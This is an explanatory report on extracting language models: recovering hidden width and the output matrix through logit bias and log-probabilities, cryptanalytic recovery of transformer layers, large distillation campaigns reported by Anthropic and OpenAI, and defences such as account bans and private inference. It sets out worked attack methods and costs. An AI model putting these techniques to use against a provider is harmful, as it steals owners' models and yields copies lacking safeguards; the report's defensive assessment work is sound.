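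*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* reports estimates of the dimension of six open models, five of which are within one of the true value. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2 model, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. Higher-precision arithmetic revealed the missing directions, but their singular values were much smaller than the rest, so the method had counted the dimensions that the model effectively used. The attacker needs logits for only part of the vocabulary, which can be any set of more than *h* tokens.

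### From the width to the matrix

The same columns also give the projection matrix, up to a linear transformation. Placed side by side, the first two columns form a matrix with rows (1, 3) for token A, (2, 1) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 5) for D. This matrix equals *W* multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix *G* with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1), whose columns are the hidden states for the two prompts. The attacker knows neither *W* nor *G*, but the multiplication preserves every linear relation between the tokens' rows. In both *W* and the product, row C is the sum of rows A and B, and row D is twice row A minus row B. A real attack combines more than *h* prompts to reduce the error.

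No number of queries can determine *W* exactly, because an owner could rotate the hidden state throughout the transformer and undo the rotation in *W* without changing any output. A rotation has only about *h*²/2 free numbers, while *G* has *h*², so rotation accounts for only about half of the remaining uncertainty. For a model with 14 million parameters, researchers removed the other half by using the fact that normalisation places every hidden state on a sphere, but the computation grows too fast for production models. Storing weights in 4 or 8 bits, as many providers do, could also help an attacker, because only one candidate matrix would then consist entirely of permitted values. Finding that matrix is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

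### What researchers took from commercial models

Attackers first had to reconstruct the logits from the top few log-probabilities and the logit bias. Take the model from the first section, with logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2 for tokens A to D. If a user adds a bias of 10 to C, its logit rises to 9. Converting the logits to log-probabilities lowers them all by the same amount, so C's log-probability is 7 higher than A's. Subtracting the bias gives −3, the gap between their original logits. With five log-probabilities in each response, one query can compare four tokens with the original top token.

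The researchers tried this on five models that OpenAI offered in January 2024, with the company's permission. OpenAI confirmed all five hidden dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. They extracted the whole matrix only for Ada and Babbage, two older models, and then deleted the data.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole matrix |
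|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The often-quoted figure of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo applies to the instruct version, and attacking the chat version would have cost about four times as much. After the researchers found the best-fitting *G*, the typical error in the weights was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. By comparison, a matrix of random starting weights was off by about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

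The outputs also revealed which of two common normalisation methods the models used. Subtracting the average column from every column lowers the count by one for a model with LayerNorm and leaves it unchanged for a model with RMSNorm. The count fell for both Ada and Babbage, which indicates that they used LayerNorm.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of GPT-3.5-turbo without confirmation from OpenAI. The service gave different answers to the same query, so they treated it as a handful of slightly different copies of the model and used the gap between two unbiased tokens to tell which copy had answered. From nearly 6,000 reconstructed outputs, they found a sharp drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values, which sets an upper limit on the width. Their best guess is 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the excess.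 They also suggest that the model had about 7 billion parameters, like most known models of that width. That inference is much weaker, because a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have many more parameters at the same width.

### What the last layer is worth

The projection matrix of the smallest LLaMA model has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, about 131 million, which is 1.9% of the model's 7 billion parameters. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the matrix has 32,000 × 8,192 entries, about 262 million, which is only 0.4% of the total. Nobody can run a model with the last layer alone, and the method does not extend to the layer before it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* explains that the counting argument relies on linearity, so even one non-linear step breaks it. The researchers see no immediate practical consequences from the loss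 of the last layer.

Knowing how the rows of a model's output matrix are related makes other attacks cheaper. If an attacker knows that token C's row is the sum of A's and B's, and that D's is twice A's minus B's, the logits of A and B are enough to calculate all four. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this makes full outputs about 25 times cheaper to obtain for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. That would help someone training a surrogate on full lists of probabilities.

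The subspace also works as a fingerprint because it changes whenever *W* changes. If the logits change but the subspace does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained the model without changing the last layer. Full retraining changes both. Finlayson and colleagues regard this as a benefit, since customers can detect unannounced updates and an owner can recognise a stolen copy. A thief could avoid recognition by training the copy a little further.

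### What the providers changed

The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the customary 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. OpenAI stopped the logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it returned, so attackers could no longer use the bias to bring a token into the returned list and read its score. The bias still affected which token the model chose, so the threshold search described in the first section remained possible.

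*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* improves that search by adjusting the biases of many tokens at once. The best version needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the attacker can combine biases with log-probabilities. The researchers estimate that the attack costs about ten times as much overall, which would have raised the cost of extracting Ada's matrix from $4 to about $40. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the subspace has to search only *h* tokens for each new prompt. This change therefore protects a model only by making the attack more expensive.

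Removing the logit bias altogether gives stronger protection. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it, and providers such as Anthropic that had never offered it were not vulnerable. But some customers use the bias to keep answers in a required format or to steer their style. A list of forbidden tokens would serve some of these customers without allowing the attack. Unrestricted control over the temperature (the randomness of sampling) or the number of candidate tokens could also leak logits, so these settings need checking too.

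The researchers considered several defences that leave the bias in place. A provider could limit how many biased queries a customer may send for any one prompt, since the attacker needs more than *h* logits for each. The provider would have to record every customer's queries, and a customer could get around a per-account limit by using several accounts. The limit also has to be unrelated to the true width, or it would reveal that width. A provider could also monitor for suspicious query patterns, but attackers have often evaded such systems.

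The owner could remove the leak by changing the architecture. If the last layer were split in two, with a non-linear step between the parts and more units there than tokens in the vocabulary, the logits would no longer be confined to a small subspace. The second part would need more parameters than the square of the vocabulary size, which is over a billion for 32,000 tokens.

### What noise does to the count

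Adding random noise to the logits creates small singular values in directions that the model doesn't use, but the large ones remain. Counting the large singular values fails only when the noise produces singular values as large as the model's smallest. For a table of *n* prompts and *m* tokens filled with independent errors of typical size σ, the largest singular value is about σ(√*n* + √*m*). With 5,000 prompts, 5,000 tokens and errors of 0.01, that is about 1.4.

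An attacker can respond by sending more prompts. Four times as many would roughly double the model's own singular values, while the largest one from the noise would rise by only half, to about 2.1. The benefit tapers off once the prompts far outnumber the tokens. Noise that reliably hides the count therefore has to be large compared with the model's weakest directions, and customers who use the scores will notice it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* tested noise by measuring the error in the recovered matrix instead of the count. Each prompt always got the same noise, so repeating a query would not have averaged it away. More noise made the matrix less accurate and the outputs less useful.

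Lowering the precision of the model's weights did not have this effect. The researchers reduced the weights of the smallest LLaMA model from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries.

Noise can mislead an attacker more effectively if the owner gives it structure. In one experiment, researchers added 256 artificial columns to GPT-2's projection matrix and fed them random numbers in place of hidden values. The columns were small enough to leave the predictions almost unchanged, but large enough to count as real directions, so the model's width appeared to be 1,024 instead of 768. This hides the true width, but the attacker still learns an upper limit on it.

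### Reading the number format from 20 log-probabilities

An interface can reveal something about a model's internals even if it doesn't offer a logit bias. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2026) showed that the log-probabilities from a single call can identify the number format of the logits. Each format can represent only certain values. In BF16, for example, a 16-bit format widely used for language models, the values between 16 and 32 are multiples of 0.125.

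Suppose the logits are 20.125, 18.5 and 17.875. The softmax subtracts about 20.389 from each, and the service returns −0.264, −1.889 and −2.514. None of these is a multiple of 0.125, but adding 20.389 to each recovers the logits, which all are. The attacker doesn't know what number to add, so they try many and check whether any of them makes every result a value the format allows. Logits in a finer format, such as 32-bit FP32, would almost never pass the test for BF16 by chance on 20 values. Every BF16 value is also a valid FP32 value, so the attacker chooses the coarsest format that fits.

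With this method, Zhang and colleagues found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A provider may convert numbers just before the last step, so earlier layers may use a different format. Still, an owner who returns precise log-probabilities can't count on keeping the logit format secret. Rounding the scores more coarsely than the format does would make the pattern harder to detect.

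### Recovering attention and feed-forward layers

Most of a transformer's parameters are in a stack of blocks between the input and the last layer. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes the result. In 2026, researchers showed how to recover both kinds of layer when an attacker can query them directly with chosen vectors.

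An attention head gives each token a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. With a single token, the weight must be 1, so the output shows how the head transforms that token. With two tokens, the weight of the first is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), where *s* is the difference between their scores. This is the logistic regression formula, which the attacker can invert in the same way. The scores depend on a *d* × *d* matrix, where *d* is the length of the token vectors, and each well-chosen query measures one entry. Recovering a single head takes on the order of *d*² queries, according to *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), which presents this as theory with no immediate implications for deployed models.

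Real attention layers add up the outputs of several heads, so the attacker also has to separate them. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) does this by checking which measurements fit together consistently across queries, since only those from the same head do. It also covers a model in which a ReLU feed-forward layer without biases follows the attention layer. Reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of the attention output, and ReLU(*z*) − ReLU(−*z*) equals *z*. Subtracting the response to the negated input from the response to the original therefore leaves a linear function of the attention output.

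Current transformers often use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, in their feed-forward layers. These have no kinks, but Asselineau and colleagues had already shown that attackers can use higher-order derivatives instead. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) applied a related idea to trained image models. They used 8,193 queries to measure the curvature of a layer's output and recovered the directions of the layer's incoming weights. The average cosine between true and recovered directions was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, where 1 is a perfect match. A cosine of 0.92 is an angle of about 23 degrees, so this recovery is much rougher than those of ReLU networks. Even so, after they fitted the layer's remaining parameters and put the recovered layer back into the model, its predictions agreed with the original's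 on more than 92% of images.

Rounding and random noise substantially reduced recovery when the attack used a fixed step size. When Hasan and Vassilev adapted the step size, the average cosine returned to 0.92 with rounding and 0.91 with noise.

### A full block in 16-bit arithmetic

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) covers a block that combines the two kinds of layer with the normalisation and residual connections found in current models. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. The attacker sees only the last token's vector after both layers, and has to separate the two layers' effects.

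The attack begins with inputs whose last token is a vector of zeros. This makes all attention scores zero, so every token receives equal weight and the attacker can estimate the combined effect of the heads. The attacker then uses one-token inputs to calculate the attention layer's contribution, subtracts what passes through the residual connection, and obtains input-output pairs for the feed-forward layer alone. They fit a new layer to these pairs instead of looking for kinks with tiny steps, because 16-bit rounding would hide the effect of such steps. Once the feed-forward layer is known, the attacker works backwards from the block's output to the attention output and separates the heads. A final stage adjusts all the parameters together to match the observed outputs.

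The researchers ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and every run succeeded. Extracting the largest block, which had 1,049,088 parameters, took 268,088 queries in BF16, or 0.26 per parameter. A block of the same width with a ReLU feed-forward layer took 0.47 per parameter. These ratios are lower than in the first section, where five parameters took five queries, because each query here returns a vector of 256 numbers. For the largest block, the attacker received about 65 numbers per parameter.

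Across all runs, the error in the copy's output was at most 0.11% in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16. Neighbouring numbers are up to about 0.1% apart in FP16 and 0.8% apart in BF16, so the copies were accurate to roughly one rounding step. Individual parameters could be further off, with an error of 3% for the worst unit in the largest ReLU block in BF16.

The targets were synthetic, with randomly drawn weights. Training can produce units that nearly duplicate one another or rarely activate, which makes them harder to separate. Zheng and colleagues leave trained language models to future work.

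*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*, published by Lin, Ma and colleagues in November 2026, describes a method that recovers several blocks in sequence by changing the scale of the inputs to separate one layer's effect from another's. It can handle rotary positional encodings, a common way of representing token positions, if the attacker knows them. However, the attacker must see the final vectors for all tokens, and the experiments used 128-bit arithmetic on small synthetic models. The other method works at realistic precision, but neither paper demonstrates the recovery of several layers at that precision.

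### How far a text interface is from this access

The conditions of the block attack differ from those of a commercial text service in almost every respect.

| | Attack by Zheng and colleagues | Typical text service |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any vectors up to a size limit | Tokens from a fixed vocabulary |
| Output | The block's full output vector for the last token | Text, sometimes with a few log-probabilities |
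| Token positions | The block ignores them, apart from the last | The model takes them into account |
| Architecture | Known in full | Often secret |
| Depth | One block | Dozens of blocks |

The output side of the gap is easier to narrow. If an interface lets an attacker reconstruct full lists of logits, the attacker can use the recovered last layer to convert each list into the model's final hidden state, up to the unknown matrix *G*. In the toy model, the attacker can tell from the logits that the hidden state for prompt 3 equals the one for prompt 2 minus the one for prompt 1, without learning its actual numbers.

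Nothing comparable is available on the input side. The attack requires a token vector of zeros, pairs of vectors with opposite signs, and small adjustments in chosen directions. A text service turns each token into one of a fixed set of vectors, and an attacker has no reason to expect that set to include the ones they need. They would have to find a method that works with the available vectors, most of which they don't know.

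Depth is the other large obstacle. GPT-3 has 96 blocks, and an attacker must separate the effect of each from all the others. If every recovered block added an independent error of 0.8%, the total after 96 blocks would be around 8%, or more than 100% if the errors compounded fully. These figures are only illustrative, since normalisation and a final round of fitting could reduce the error, but nobody has shown how errors behave at that depth. Qaiss and colleagues met a similar problem in an attack that reads weights from a chip's power consumption. The number of measurements they needed seemed to grow exponentially with the number of layers. They concluded that recovering a whole modern language model would take new techniques, and that better equipment and more measurements would probably not be enough.

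The number of queries an attacker needs looks like a smaller problem. When Zheng and colleagues doubled the width of their blocks, the number of parameters quadrupled, but the number of queries only slightly more than doubled. So an owner should not treat a query limit as the main barrier if an attacker can already send vectors and read vectors back.

Some systems offer that kind of access. In split inference, one machine runs part of a model and passes its internal vectors to another. Hasan and Vassilev name this as a setting where an attacker might query a layer directly. Some private inference systems give the client internal vectors in shuffled order. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) undid the shuffling and recovered weights of GPT-2 and Pythia-70m, a small open model, for about $1 in queries. Anyone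 assessing a language model should therefore list every interface that accepts vectors in place of text or returns hidden states, including those for business partners and internal tools, and assess each separately from the public text service.

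## Judging whether behaviour can be copied without the weights

A competitor can build a model that does the same work as another without having its weights, by collecting the original's answers and training a new model to give similar ones. Text answers are enough, and the competitor needs no specially constructed inputs or knowledge of the architecture. The obstacles that stop an outsider from recovering a language model's inner layers don't prevent this kind of copying.

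### Training a surrogate

The copier chooses inputs that resemble the tasks the surrogate will handle, sends them to the service and stores the answers. They then run the surrogate, usually a model already trained on other data, on the same inputs and gradually adjust its weights to bring its answers closer to the stored ones. Developers call this distillation, and many use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

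For a model that chooses among several answers, a common measure of the difference is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *q*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that the original gives to answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the probability that the surrogate gives to it. The four-answer model in the first section returned probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. A surrogate that returns the same probabilities has a loss of 0.75, the lowest possible. One that gives A 0.70 and the other three answers 0.10 each has a loss of 0.94, so training will correct it.

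If the service returns only the label, the copier has to treat A as certain, and the loss becomes −ln *q* for A alone. Both surrogates then have a loss of 0.36, so training favours neither. Training can lower the loss only by raising A's probability towards 1, away from the original's 0.70. To learn how close B came, the copier has to query similar inputs until the label changes. That is why Tramèr and colleagues needed about fifty times as many queries when they had only labels. Noise in the scores also obscures this information, though training on many answers averages out some of the noise.

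According to Biswas and colleagues, a single label from *K* classes carries at most log₂ *K* bits, or two bits for four classes. A language model's answer carries far more because it is a long series of such choices. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, so a 1,000-token answer could carry up to about 17,000 bits. The real figure is lower because much of any text is predictable. The surrogate learns by predicting each token from the ones before it.

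Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes current distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* as using a stronger model to write training data. The term originally meant matching the teacher's whole probability distribution, which commercial interfaces do not reveal. An owner who stops returning scores therefore makes each answer less informative but does not stop the copying.

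### Agreement says nothing about the weights

A surrogate may have a different number of layers from the original, in which case most of its weights have no counterpart. Even with the same architecture, different weights can give the same labels, as with the linear model in the first section.

Biswas and colleagues note that accurately recovered weight directions need not add up to a useful classifier. On two CIFAR-10 networks, they combined partly recovered weights with training on labels. The resulting surrogates agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, compared with about 10% for guessing among the ten classes. On three measures of behaviour, they still came closer to the originals than ordinary distillation did. A surrogate can therefore be poor even when its target is small, so an assessor has to measure how good a surrogate would be.

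### What a copy captures

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often show customers only a summary of it. Anthropic measured how much this hinders copying by training one model on the full reasoning of its Claude Opus 4.8 model and another on summaries. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, and the second scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article about the company's defences.

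The gap of 8.6 points amounts to 43 problems. 许 gives neither the number of answers collected nor the size of the copies, so the comparison doesn't show how many answers or how large a model a copy of this quality requires. The article also omits the model's score before this training, so an owner can't judge how much the summaries improved it. Even with the full reasoning hidden, the copier obtained a model that solved seven problems in ten.

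OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tasks. Models trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher than models trained on summaries and final answers, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that the models trained on exact reasoning also did better after a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successful attempts.

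Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that data easily obtained from current interfaces, followed by reinforcement learning, improved a copy's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning would have. The difference from OpenAI's finding may come from the tasks or the amount of further training. Either way, an owner shouldn't assume that a gap measured straight after distillation will last, because a serious copier will keep training.

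Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A developer with no training data of its own for some skill can gain a lot from a strong model's answers. But researchers have also seen a teacher model's answers make the student worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem. A copy can even overtake its source, as when Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus. Lambert credits much of this to Anthropic's own distillation from Opus.

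Reinforcement learning limits what a copier can take from a model's outputs. Most of the computation in this stage goes into the student model's own attempts at tasks, and the original model's answers can't replace those. The copier still needs the hardware and skill to run the stage, though they can use the original to write practice tasks or grade the attempts.

A copy is also likely to lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic warns in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that developers have released distilled models without protections to match their abilities. The copier chooses which answers to train on and can easily leave out every refusal. The loss of safeguards matters much more to an owner whose model could help someone carry out a cyberattack than to one who fears only lost sales.

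### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the fullest public record of large-scale copying. The company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. The last column of the table is based on Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

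| Developer | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Implied tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grades for other answers; rewording of politically sensitive material | 1.5 to 3.75 billion |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use | 130 to 325 billion |

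The token figures are rough. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, all three campaigns together would have yielded about 17 billion tokens, less than the 20 billion in the collection of example answers used to train Olmo 3.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and sometimes reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Some accounts attributed to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the MiniMax campaign, nearly half the traffic moved to it within 24 hours, which suggests that those copying a model have to keep collecting outputs to stay up to date.

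This is reasonable evidence of who sent the requests, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic holds the logs. The logs also can't show which answers were used to train a finished model or how much they improved it.

### OpenAI and the US agencies

In September 2026, OpenAI described a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, which copiers can sometimes get a model to reveal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

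OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, but was unsure whether all of it was connected. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide any, citing security. The account is therefore better evidence that the campaign took place than of who ran it.

The same month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese developers copying American models. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. They said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

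The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because a developer can collect a great deal of data and still owe most of its progress to other work. The advisory also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1's release in early 2025. The mistake may lie only in the stated period, but it is a reason to treat the lists with caution.

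### How much did the copying contribute?

The sharpest dispute concerns Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop it, and the September advisory repeated the charge. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own architecture. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

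A Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied that Fable had come out only about two weeks before K3, and joked that training a frontier model in that time would be a world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. This is a good argument against the claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable, but a weaker one against the narrower charge that Moonshot used Fable's answers late in training, since that stage can be much shorter than building a model from scratch. The argument also holds only if Moonshot had no earlier access to Fable.

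The Chinese government also rejected the accusations and insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) quotes researchers who saw no evidence for the claims. Some of them pointed to K3's technical innovations.

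Lambert, writing after Anthropic's February post, judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on a new model and were probably the work of a small team, but that the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Lambert still does not consider distillation a crucial factor in these companies' abilities, and argues in Interconnects that it appeals mainly as a substitute for scarce chips, since buying answers is easier than smuggling hardware.

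Nobody outside the companies can determine how large the contribution was without seeing how they trained their models. It is less disputed that people collected answers on this scale through ordinary commercial access, so an assessor can still draw on that.

### Measures that act on accounts

A single request from a copier can look like any other customer's. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. That prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Detection therefore depends on linking accounts through their timing, payment details and prompts. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large company.

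A limit on each account does little by itself. The campaigns in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges per account, and the users that OpenAI flagged on 24 and 25 July had sent about four suspicious prompts each. Resellers keep the volume per account low by spreading requests over many accounts and replacing those that a provider bans. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

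Providers have responded by banning whole networks of accounts. OpenAI reports removing thousands to tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, according to 新智元, and it tightened its sign-up controls after the July campaign. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It also lowers the usage limits of accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and has charged for some blocked requests since September. These counts measure the providers' effort better than its effect, because a rise in bans could mean better detection or more copiers, and neither count measures how much data got through.

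### Measures that act on outputs

Anthropic also restricts which accounts and models can reuse stored reasoning, and runs classifiers that block attempts to extract it. In October 2026, the company reported "early evidence" that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers, measured in reasoning tokens, by around 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

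The 99% fall is in extracted reasoning and excludes final answers, which copiers can also train on. It can count only the distillers Anthropic had recognised, so it would miss any campaign that escaped notice. It also measures how much data was collected, not how good the copies were. In Anthropic's own comparison, replacing all of the full reasoning with summaries lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, so a 99% fall in extracted reasoning does not mean a 99% fall in what a copier can learn.

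OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, distinguishes protecting individual responses from acting against coordinated campaigns. To test the protection of individual responses, OpenAI had six AI models try to obtain protected reasoning. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates held for single attempts outside the tests, about 8,600 of the 16,000 suspicious prompts of late July would have succeeded against the older model and about 32 against the newer one.

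That is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes both figures as averages from internal tests, so one method could still work more often than the rest. Copiers will also look for new methods. Like Anthropic's figure, the test concerns hidden reasoning and provides little evidence about copying from ordinary answers.

These defences also cause problems for other customers. Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag some legitimate requests, though fewer than 0.1%. Some developers had to change their software to fit the new rules, and 许 reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. O’Shei objects that hiding a model's reasoning lets a faulty automated process run for longer, because customers need to see the reasoning to notice that something is going wrong.

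The US agencies also recommend altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the copiers learn less from them. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence will work if the outputs still let a copier roughly reconstruct the model's reasoning. They see more promise in defences based on analysing many requests together.

### Testing a model for this exposure

A defence against weight recovery may do nothing to stop someone copying the model's behaviour. An owner can train a network to resist attacks on its ReLU units, or remove the logit bias and log-probabilities from a language model, but the service will still return the answers that customers pay for, and those answers can be used to train a copy. An assessor should therefore report the two risks separately. For a large language model behind a text interface, the risk of copied behaviour is much greater than the risk of weight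 recovery.

An owner can test whether a model's behaviour can be copied by trying to copy it. They take an openly available model, train it on exactly what the interface returns, and test it on the tasks that make the original valuable. The open model's score before this training is the baseline. It also helps to train a second copy on answers from a free model. If that copy does just as well, a competitor gains little from the original's answers that they couldn't get elsewhere. Both copies should then go through reinforcement learning before the final comparison, because Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences look effective only until the copy has had this further training.

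Repeating the test with 10,000, 100,000 and a million answers shows how much data a useful copy needs. The provider can compare that number with what a network of accounts could collect. Under a cap of 100 requests per account per day, 24,000 accounts could still send 2.4 million requests a day and would pass 16 million within a week. The cap protects the model only if the provider can recognise that the accounts belong together. If other companies resell the model, the provider also needs their records, because a copier can divide the requests among resellers.

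## Checking what private inference hides from the client

Providers that look for copiers compare requests across accounts, but private inference is designed to hide those requests from them. As the first section explained, a client can extract a model from the model's answers even when the protocol is flawless. Some protocols also give a dishonest client a better attack than an ordinary interface would.

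### Computing on numbers the server can't read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the client picks a secret number, 101, and hides each input by adding a random multiple of it. An input of 3 becomes 3 + 47 × 101 = 4,750, and an input of 5 becomes 5 + 82 × 101 = 8,287. The server applies its model, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + 4, to the hidden numbers and sends back the result, 17,791. The client divides by 101 and keeps the remainder, 15, which is the correct score for 3 and 5. The server has not seen the inputs or the score, and the client has not seen the coefficients.

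This toy version is easy to break. Real schemes also add small random errors, so that reading an input without the key requires solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. *HE-MAN* (Nocker, Drexel and colleagues, 2023) describes a complete exchange. The server derives encryption settings from its model and sends them to the client. The client generates a secret key, which it keeps, and an evaluation key, which lets the server compute on encrypted data but not decrypt it. The client then encrypts its input, the server runs the model on the encrypted input, and the client decrypts the result.

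The schemes support only addition and multiplication efficiently, and a ReLU is neither. Developers can replace it with a polynomial or use a slower technique that looks up the function's value under encryption. Deep networks take a lot of computation either way. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that even optimised systems need about a minute to process one image with ResNet50, a standard image network.

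### Splitting each value between the parties

Hybrid protocols reduce this overhead by using encryption only for the linear layers. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes how the client and server compute the ReLU layers together. Suppose that a unit's weighted sum is −3. The server has computed this sum under encryption, so it can't read the value. It subtracts a random mask, say 10, and sends the result to the client, who decrypts −13. The client's −13 and the server's 10 are called secret shares, because they add up to the hidden value but neither reveals it alone.

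The parties then feed their shares into a joint computation, often a garbled circuit, which is a scrambled set of logic gates that one party prepares and the other evaluates without learning the values inside. The circuit adds the shares, applies the ReLU and splits the result with a new mask. Here the ReLU gives 0, so with a mask of 4 the client receives −4 and the server keeps 4. The client encrypts −4 and sends it back, the server adds 4 under encryption, and the next linear layer begins. After the last layer, the server sends its final share and the client adds it to its own to get the answer.

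The masks protect the weights. Reagen, Choi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Cheetah* that a client who saw the true values going into and out of a linear layer could easily work out its weights. This would be the five-query attack applied to one layer at a time. Real protocols do all arithmetic modulo a large number, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number in the range, whatever the hidden value is.

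### What the proof guarantees

Cryptographers define privacy by comparing the protocol with an ideal arrangement in which a trusted third party takes the weights and the input, runs the model and gives the client only the answer. The client's "view" is everything it holds and receives while the protocol runs. The protocol keeps the weights private if an efficient program, called a simulator, can produce a convincing imitation of that view from the input *x* and the answer *f*(*x*) alone:

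View(*x*, *W*) ≈ Sim(*x*, *f*(*x*))

The symbol ≈ means that no efficient test can distinguish the two sides. The weights *W* affect the right-hand side only through the answer. In the example above, the simulator could replace −13 with a random number, because a masked value is random. Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *SLIP-SEC* for a model split between a trusted server and an untrusted device. They explain that anything the device can compute from the protocol's messages, it could also compute from the input, the answer and its own part of the model.

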